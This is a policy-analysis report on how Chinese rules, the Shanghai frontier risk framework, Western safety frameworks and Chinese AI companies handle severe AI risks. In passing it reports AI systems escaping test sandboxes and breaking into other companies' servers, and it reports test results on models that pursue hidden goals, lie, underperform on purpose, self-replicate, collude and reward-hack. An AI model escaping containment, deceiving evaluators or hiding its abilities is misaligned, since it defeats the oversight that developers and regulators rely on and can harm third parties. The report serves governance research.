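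A newer rule does apply before release. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures on AI ethics review on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects need a further expert review. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that qualification.

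In principle a committee could refuse a training run, which is the closest the Chinese rules come to a check on training. But the company sets up the committee itself or pays an outside centre to do the review. Much also depends on whether a large training run counts as a high-risk project. According to the newsletter, later standards will probably supply most of the operational detail.

### Newer laws, guides and drafts

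| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, new Article 20 | Revised 28 October 2025 | Law, addressed to the state | Support AI and improve oversight | None for developers |
| TC260 emergency-response guide | 22 September 2025 | Voluntary guide | Prepare for, grade and report incidents | None of its own |
| Policy on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | Policy document | Keep agents within their permissions; filing and tests in sensitive sectors | No fines in its governance provisions |
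| Agent-safety standard | In drafting, September 2026 | None yet; mandatory once issued | Not settled | Not settled |
| Export registration | 16 October 2026 | In force | Register listed technology before transferring it abroad | Presumably under foreign trade law |
| Revised export catalogue | Draft, 16 October 2026 | None yet | Obtain a licence, or do not export | Presumably under foreign trade law |
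| General AI law | No official draft published | None | None | None |

The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law promises state support for research, data and computing power, along with better ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. It is in a chapter on support and promotion, and AI Safety in China reads it as a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers. It may still help regulators later, because Chinese ministries cite laws as the basis for their own rules, as the 2023 measures do in their first article. A ministry that wanted to regulate AI risks more strictly could now cite this clause.

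TC260's emergency guide is more practical. It sorts incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels by the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the social harm. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be in the top level. Companies should form response teams, run drills, monitor their models, contain incidents by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators of significant incidents. AI Safety in China describes notification as a requirement, but a practice guide cannot create a legal duty by itself. The guide is written for companies running services and has no procedure for a model that escapes human control.

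### The policy on agents

The May 2026 policy, which the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued jointly, comes closer to that problem. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it lists "loss of operational control" among the risks that agent security should guard against, along with data poisoning, privacy leaks and algorithm tampering. The other risks listed suggest that the phrase refers to an engineering fault more than a threat to humanity.

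The translated text of the policy calls for the development of tools to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, in a passage on strengthening the technology. It does not specify any consequences for developers without such tools. Outlook India reports the passage as a requirement that developers get better at these tasks, which is stronger than the translated wording. The firmest provision covers sensitive sectors and key industries, where regulators are to decide which uses of agents are permissible and can impose filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the policy relies mostly on self-assessment and platform rules.

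All of this concerns agents in use. The policy is also a plan to expand their use, with 19 areas of application, and Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) links it to a target of 70% adoption for smart terminals and agents by 2027. Geopolitechs calls the approach "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts find American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. That argument is reasonable for an agent in a bank, but less convincing for a model under test that has already got around its permissions.

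The mandatory standard could turn some of this into law. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters, in a report carried by Outlook India, that it would be the first of its kind in the world. TC260 has also published a 90-page study of agents, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. According to AI Safety in China, the study is mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, though it also proposes limits on autonomy and provisions for human intervention. If the mandatory standard follows the study, it will set rules for how companies build and deploy agents, but probably include little on how large a model they may train.

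### Export controls with a compute threshold

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), 23 of them are AI technologies. The proposed bans cover certain tools for generating malicious code, models trained on what China classes as "core data", and high-performance agents for settings such as defence and critical infrastructure.

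The entry most relevant to a training pause would require a licence to export the core technology of large models. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains that a model qualifies if its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it meets a test of global leadership. The entry covers weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training methods. The Straits Times says the parameter test applies to models trained on "important data", but the law firm treats the data rule as a separate entry.

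Chinese officials have written a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP into a draft legal instrument, the same figure that the revoked American order used for reporting. A company would have to know how much compute it had used to tell whether it needed a licence, which would be helpful groundwork for a pause. But the rule would apply only when a company moves technology out of China, so a company could train a model far above the threshold within China without applying for a licence.

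The exceptions are also generous. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026), the commerce ministry said that selling access to a model over the internet would not count as exporting it. Open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as the company declared them. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to keep AI under human control, and that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of proliferation and loss of control. Safety is unlikely to be the only motive, since the same package covers solar technology.

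The catalogue was still a draft when Akin wrote on 20 November, five days after the deadline for comments. But since 16 October companies have had to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of it to a foreign owner, including for transfers already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for such an interim scheme in earlier revisions, and suggests that Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license.

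### A general AI law

A general AI law could give regulators the power they lack over training, but China does not seem close to passing one. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The only AI laws listed in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents up to 23 October 2026, are proposals by scholars.

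Those proposals have begun to address extreme risks. AI Safety in China reports that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want developers to monitor and assess foundation models throughout their life, and to take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control. A third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026 that leaves the details to later regulations. Its prohibitions concern uses of AI, such as terrorism and mass surveillance. The same month, two state media articles argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

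### If an unreleased model escaped

An unreleased model being tested by a Chinese company could get out of its test environment and break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The following month, according to Outlook India, researchers said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The 2023 measures would not apply to the model, because the public has no access to it. The policy on agents mentions the problem but does not require the company to notify anyone. TC260's guide has a reporting procedure, but it is for service providers, and its examples of cyberattacks are attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model. Even if the model copied its weights to a foreign server, the export registration scheme would be poorly suited to the case, because it was designed for sales, licences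 and changes of ownership.

That leaves ordinary cybersecurity law, which has long required companies that run networks to report security incidents to the authorities. The company whose servers the model attacked would have the clearest duty to report. The developer would probably have to report too if the escape counted as an incident on its own network, but none of the AI texts says so. Reports would probably go to the CAC and the police.

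Police investigating the break-in could presumably disconnect or seize the machines, which would stop the model as a side effect. The CAC could suspend the company's public chatbot if it found a breach there. Neither power is designed to keep training stopped until the developer has shown that the model is safe. Still, it is hard to imagine a Chinese company refusing if the CAC called and told it to stop.

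### Evidence of informal power

That last judgement rests on the state's general power over companies, and the public evidence for it in AI is indirect. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to Outlook India, and released major products once the rules were in force. This shows that companies will wait for the regulator, but not that anyone ordered them to, since a company might sensibly hold back a product until it knows the rules.

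The case of Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, shows how far the state will go when it intervenes. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks blocked Meta's purchase of the company and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The office used a formal power that carries wide discretion. The export rules give the commerce ministry similar discretion, because it can require registration in any further situation it specifies. However, officials do not use their influence on everything they might worry about, since the laboratory heads who spoke to Graylin in July 2026 felt no pressure to stop publishing weights.

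All these cases concern launches, ownership or transfers abroad, and none involves officials stopping a training run for safety reasons. An informal order might never become public, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that Beijing could not stop one. Beijing can write new rules quickly. The 2023 measures went from draft to final text in three months, and export registration took effect on the day the ministries announced it. If China's leaders agreed to a pause, the gap in the present rules would probably not delay them for long. But a foreign government could not rely on the present rules to ensure that Chinese training had stopped.

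## The Shanghai frontier risk framework compared with American and European ones

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which attempts to define the point at which a developer must stop work on a dangerous model. China's binding AI rules do not define one. The framework is voluntary, and according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), it is meant to set an example for developers of general-purpose models. The framework closely resembles the safety policies of American AI companies, so comparing them is a fair way to find out how far Chinese and Western specialists agree about when to stop.

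The laboratory published test results alongside the first edition and updated them in February 2026. Version 2.0 of the framework came out that July. In November Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, added a companion for open-weight models.

### Risk domains, lines and zones

The website for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks into four domains by their source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from mistakes by operators or models in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between the technology and existing institutions.

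The website's definition of loss of control is stricter than most official uses of *shikong*. It requires AI to be operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This can happen actively, when a system works against its overseers, or passively, as people gradually give up supervision. Under this definition, the malfunctioning warehouse robot in TC260's framework would be an accident.

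To judge a model, analysts start from an outcome they consider unacceptable, which they call a red line. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". They then work out scenarios that could lead to that outcome, and treat signs of those scenarios as yellow lines, or early warnings. Each scenario combines a deployment environment (where and how people use the model), a threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and an enabling capability (what the model must be able to do). A model that writes working attack code might therefore be acceptable inside a security company that vets its users, but not as a free download.

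*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) sorts models into three zones: green, yellow and red. Developers can release a green model routinely and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red model should suspend "development and/or deployment" until it has adequately reduced the risk.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the companion framework for open models, uses a fourth dimension, societal resilience. This is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for instance through good cybersecurity or compulsory screening of DNA orders. A model crosses the threshold when the other three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. The framework recommends judging all four dimensions together rather than setting a separate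 test for each.

I would expect two competent reviewers to disagree often under this method, because nothing in it fixes how much resilience offsets how much capability.

The threshold would also vary by country. A government confident in its cyber defences could let its developers continue with a model that another government considered red, and both would be applying the framework correctly. This variation is workable when a single company uses the framework for its own decisions, but it would be awkward in a treaty, especially since weights that a company publishes in one country soon reach all the others.

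### What the tests found

The first round covered 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, nine American and one French, and 13 had open weights. The laboratory first measured general ability on 12 benchmarks, partly with Inspect AI, a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 61.2, and DeepSeek-R1 was the best Chinese model, at 50.3. The laboratory then tested for seven kinds of danger.

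| Area | What the tests looked for | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text; carrying an attack from analysis to working exploit | No model past the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while pursuing another | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying its own weights and software to other machines unsupervised | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
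| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge; correcting laboratory protocols | Could not rule out yellow for most |
| Collusion | Several agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

No model reached a red zone. Newer models did tend to score worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

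The row on AI research reports a test for hidden goals, though readers could take the row's name to mean AI systems building their successors. A good result therefore provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement, one of the main reasons people give for wanting a pause.

The persuasion result shows that a zone rating has little effect unless someone acts on it. Most of the models were in the yellow zone, which calls for controlled deployment, but the developers of 13 of the 18 had already published the weights. Shanghai AI Laboratory was testing other organisations' finished products and had no power to restrict them. Its biological finding resembles the one that led several Western companies to add safeguards in 2025, but those companies still controlled their models when they made the finding.

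*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round of tests, which covered 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. It updates five of the seven areas, leaving out biology and collusion. In the hacking exercises, models solved easy and moderate problems quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also rarely recovered from a failed first attempt. Liu and colleagues added 17 scenarios to their benchmark for autonomous attacks, bringing it to 32 test environments.

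Their work on deception found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1–5% of its training data was flawed. Other experiments studied agents that can pick up unsafe habits as they build up their own memories and tools. Reminding these agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. A training method against manipulation worked better, reducing shifts in opinion by up to 62.36% without harming general ability.

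The cyber results were soon out of date. Liu and colleagues stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, less than six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices on Concordia's separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A framework that relies on early warnings needs much more frequent testing than a report every seven months provides.

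### What changes when the weights are public

Version 2.0 of the framework manages yellow models by checking customers' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people use the models. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a developer loses all three controls when it publishes the weights. Users can also remove a model's safety training, sometimes with a few harmful examples. Most people lack the skill to do this to a large model, but a well-resourced group can do it once and upload the result for everyone.

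The companion therefore recommends lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Before release, developers should fine-tune a model for harmful purposes and judge it by the most harmful version they can produce. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. A user could still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it.

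Open models fall into the same zones, but the consequences differ. A developer can fully release a green model. A yellow one needs a staged release or restricted access, and Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's gradual release of GLM-5.3 as an example. The developer suspends the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, hosting platforms and others who work with it are responsible for responding.

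Two choices in the companion seem too lenient. The first is its use of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. By this measure, an open model that only matches cheap existing tools adds very little danger. The measure is sensible for a single release, but if each developer compares its model with the last one somebody else published, the accepted level of danger can keep rising. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases add up, and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

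They also leave out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be true of the likelihood that a model misbehaves, but it is less convincing for the consequences, since a developer can shut down a closed model on its own servers but not thousands of private copies. Z.AI publishes model weights itself, so it has a commercial interest in where these thresholds are set. Its involvement also makes the document's recommendation of lower thresholds more striking.

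### The American and European texts

The Chinese and American frameworks resemble each other partly because they have common sources. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an early paper on the yellow line, presents it as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, with first proposing such policies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025.

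Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* v3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Anthropic commits to publishing a roadmap of its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

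The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, under the AI Office's supervision.

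California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lets each company set its own capability thresholds.

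| | Shanghai framework | Anthropic v3.0 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework | EU code | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Misuse, loss of control, accidents, systemic risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Weapons, autonomous attacks or crimes, escape from control |
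| What threshold? | Yellow and red lines | Capability levels | High and Critical | Company's own risk tiers | Company's own thresholds |
| Who judges? | Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership | Company, under AI Office supervision | Company |
| What follows? | Red: suspend development, deployment or both | Report and mitigate; no unconditional pause | Critical: halt development until safeguard standards exist | Proceed only if risk is acceptable | Follow the published framework |
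| Who checks from outside? | Auditors, recommended for the strongest open models | Reviewers of some risk reports | Outside experts, at OpenAI's discretion | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; AI Office | No compulsory audit; incident reports go to the state |
| Legal force? | None | Voluntary policy | Voluntary policy | Voluntary code tied to a binding law | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

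The compute thresholds in the European and Californian texts determine which developers have duties. Neither text forbids a larger training run, so a company that passes 10²⁶ FLOP takes on more duties but can keep training.

### A model capable of severe cyberattacks

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Roughly, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that many companies use their frameworks to look for abilities that could shift the advantage from defenders to attackers. Astra is a useful case for comparing what each framework would require once a model has such abilities.

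Under OpenAI's framework, development should halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI acted before it announced the rating. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The hold shows that a company can interrupt training over safety, although the Hugging Face attack may have influenced OpenAI more than the wording of its framework did. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

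The Shanghai framework could put the same model in the yellow or red zone, depending on how it is released. Identity checks and refusals make the deployment environment safer, which supports a yellow rating with controlled access. Publishing the weights would remove those protections and make the case for red very strong. Reviewers assessing a model during training, before anyone had decided how to release it, would have to guess at the deployment environment.

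The outcome at Anthropic would depend more on the company's discretion. Earlier versions of its policy treated cyberattacks as a risk to watch and set no formal capability threshold for them. Anthropic would be expected to explain a danger this serious in its public reporting and could restrict access, but version 3.0 of the policy does not guarantee that the company would stop training.

A signatory of the EU code would have to assess the danger, because cyberattacks are on the code's compulsory list. If it found the risk unacceptable, it would have to reduce the risk before going further, and might have to withhold the model from the European market or withdraw it. The European Commission can also order restrictions or a recall under the AI Act. The Commission's most obvious power is over market access, so it has less influence over an unreleased model in California or Shanghai.

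California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal closely directs the model may fall outside that part of the definition. Liu and colleagues test for both autonomous attacks and human-directed ones, which they call autonomy and uplift. A developer covered by California's law would have to follow its published framework and summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it released a model. If the framework promised a halt, breaking that promise could violate the law.

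### Whether any framework requires training to stop

Earlier texts put more emphasis on stopping. In 2023 the UK government advised developers to be ready to pause development or deployment if they lacked the planned safeguards. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) described red lines as points at which developers "must pause AI progress" and reassess. METR (2025) lists a commitment to halt deployment among the common elements of company policies, which is a weaker promise because companies can continue training models without releasing them.

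Among the current texts, OpenAI's comes closest to an explicit training halt, but the company decides whether the condition applies and can rewrite the policy. The EU code is more enforceable. Under it, signatories may proceed with development only if they judge the risks acceptable, though companies set the initial criteria. The Shanghai framework lets developers suspend either development or deployment, so a developer could keep a model rated red private, continue training it, and still comply with the literal wording. The table in the companion document mentions only suspending release.

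Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but the company removed that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development and the world might be no safer.

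That is a reasonable argument against a unilateral pause. But dangerous abilities are most likely to appear during a close race, when the exception would apply. Other countries cannot rely much on a pledge that binds a developer only when it is well ahead. The argument does not count against a pause that covers every major developer, and arguably supports one. By Anthropic's own reasoning, such a pause would be acceptable only if it included the Chinese laboratories capable of catching up.

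OpenAI's framework has a similar provision. If another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The marginal-risk test in the Chinese companion document also depends on what others have released. Developers in both countries therefore have reasons to watch each other's standards, and a company can use another's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own.

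Under California's law, a large developer that broke its published framework could face a fine, but it could avoid this by amending the framework first and publishing its reasons. Companies therefore have some incentive to promise less. Whether a court could enforce the halt in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may depend on how that document relates to the company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to "frontier safety laws in relevant jurisdictions".

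All of these texts also require drastic measures only after tests find a dangerous ability, so they could fail if a model hides its abilities. A compute ceiling would not depend on those tests.

### Content control, open weights and the state

The technical texts have more in common than the politics might suggest. All of them cover weapons in some form, and all except Anthropic's explicitly include cyberattacks in their main risk scheme. All of them also address AI systems that escape or undermine human control, although OpenAI tracks self-improvement more directly than loss of control. On manipulation, the Shanghai framework is closer to the EU code than to OpenAI's policy, which stopped tracking persuasion as a main category in April 2025.

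The Shanghai framework's risk domains do not include political dissent, and its persuasion tests concern the use of unfair influence to change opinions, whatever those opinions are. China's binding rules do cover political content, so a Chinese developer that adopted the framework would have to pass two quite different sets of tests.

The texts differ in how they treat open weights, and the difference follows business model as much as country. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, and their policies rely on controls over users. The Chinese companion addresses what happens without those controls. Europe has also dealt with part of this problem. Tse and colleagues point out that the EU code covers open models with systemic risk, and that someone who significantly modifies a model can become legally responsible for it.

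The Shanghai framework gives the state a smaller role than one might expect from a state-backed laboratory. Its internal governance relies on company risk committees and review boards. European officials, by contrast, can demand information and fine companies, and Californian officials receive incident reports and can sue. Chinese regulators have ample power outside the framework, but the framework does not call for developers to notify them when a model crosses a red line, or give them the final say over resuming work. Regulators could change this by writing the red lines into a mandatory standard, and would then have to decide who evaluates models and how much danger is acceptable.

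## What Chinese AI companies do about severe risks

Chinese regulators do not require developers to publish tests for dangerous abilities, so most of what companies do about severe risks is voluntary. Companies made two sets of promises in 2024, and their record since then is uneven. In 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing a model's weights because the model was so good at hacking, but Chinese companies still release most models without publishing safety results.

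### The pledges of 2024

Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The commitments are voluntary, but a company that took this promise literally might have to stop training. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, which covers early 2025, reports three Chinese signatories.

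That December, the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with the think tank CAICT, launched its own, weaker AI Safety Commitments. A larger group of 17 companies endorsed them, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. They agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses (red teaming), protect data and infrastructure, and allow more outside oversight. The promise closest to catastrophic risk is to advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots, but a company could keep it and still release any model it liked. Red teaming might reveal that a model can help with weapons, but a company could also satisfy that pledge by testing for forbidden political content instead.

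CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluation. It also cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and encouraged companies to share their methods for assessing risk. Concordia AI read this as a sign of serious intent. Still, CAICT was collecting companies' own accounts to compile good practice. Like the Seoul commitments, the pledges had no inspector, and CAICT had no penalty for a company that sent nothing.

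SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found a published safety result for 31 of them, and that only nine of those results were available by launch. The 3.6% figure is a little unfair, because five years of releases presumably include many small or specialised models that there was little reason to test for severe risks, and companies may test without publishing. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers.

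SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous abilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk, but the index's reviewers still found that companies' disclosures neglected key risks.

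Part of the explanation, according to Graylin and colleagues, is that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and those rules mostly concern content. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut corners on testing. That is plausible, but it is also a convenient argument for companies that want more chips, and running existing safety benchmarks takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

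### Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected partners got access first and that only verified users could use the most sensitive cyber functions. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release before.

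Z.ai's test scores explain the caution. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, released in June. Anthropic's Mythos 5, available only to vetted organisations, scored 78.0%. In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded post-training.

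The model's hacking ability was only partly a surprise. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws but did not intend such a large gain in its ability to exploit them. Z.ai responded to the danger after it had trained the model, and it changed the release date and the safeguards but not its decision to publish.

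A two-week delay gives partners time to patch some flaws before attackers can download the model. Attackers still get the same model eventually, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used it once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their most capable cyber models to registered organisations, but they have set no date for public download. During the delay, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

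The delay may even have been good marketing, since withholding a model because of its hacking ability also advertises that ability. Baptista and Chen noted that the announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-access programme for Mythos. But China's published rules did not require Z.ai to hold anything back, and its delay gives other Chinese companies a precedent to follow.

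The quality of the safeguards is harder to judge. The model card reports 16 benchmarks of ability, three of them in cybersecurity, but no results from the safety assessment that justified the delay. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found the safeguards weak, though they acknowledged that the model's abilities also help defenders. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been milder about the previous model, calling its performance on safeguards and security "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

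Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* (2026) points out that the stock market listing disclosures of Z.ai and MiniMax help show how large Chinese developers describe AI safety. Companies have a legal reason to be careful about what they tell investors, which they lack when they sign a trade body's pledge. However, a prospectus focuses on risks to shareholders, so it is more likely to discuss at length the risk that a regulator suspends the company's chatbot than the risk that the chatbot helps someone start an epidemic.

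### Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Tsinghua CISS calls it the largest open-weight model to date. In August it got past a British test sandbox, as The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also reported. In October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyber offence. By then K3's weights had been public for about three months, so new restrictions could apply to people using Moonshot's own service but not to those running a downloaded copy.

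Moonshot's staff have disagreed about whether to publish model weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites technicians who said the research team favoured openness because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. Neither team's reported reason was safety, but if Moonshot does close its models, it may gain the ability to withdraw a dangerous one as a side effect.

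ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes some of its models and keeps others closed. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. The department could matter a great deal, because ByteDance has far more money than most Chinese AI start-ups and keeps control of its closed models. But a social media company also has plenty of ordinary *anquan* work in content and data security, and the department might do only that and never test a model for dangerous abilities. Published evaluations or a delayed launch would be better evidence that ByteDance is acting on severe risks.

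DeepSeek has done more that outsiders can examine. It has described how it reduces reward hacking in agents, which happens when a model in training finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the task properly. This is a routine engineering problem, since a model that cheats in training learns less. It also has a severe form, the break-ins by score-seeking models that TC260 described in its 2026 framework. Work on reward hacking may therefore reduce a catastrophic risk even if a company does it mainly to improve its product.

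DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. The two organisations agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Those terms address some of the usual complaints about company-funded evaluations. In 2025, reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* found that external reviews across the industry were "far from independent".

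Concordia still depends partly on DeepSeek, which chose it as the evaluator and can decide not to commission another assessment. The number in the model's name suggests a version from 13 August. If so, the assessment came more than three months later, too late to influence the model's release. Concordia also wrote the open-weight risk framework with Z.ai, and much of what English-language readers know about Chinese companies' safety work comes from its newsletter. None of this means its findings are wrong, but China would benefit from more than one such evaluator, preferably including some that do not work for the companies they assess.

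### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which published its first report in late 2025, lets readers compare companies without relying on what they choose to disclose. It covers models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

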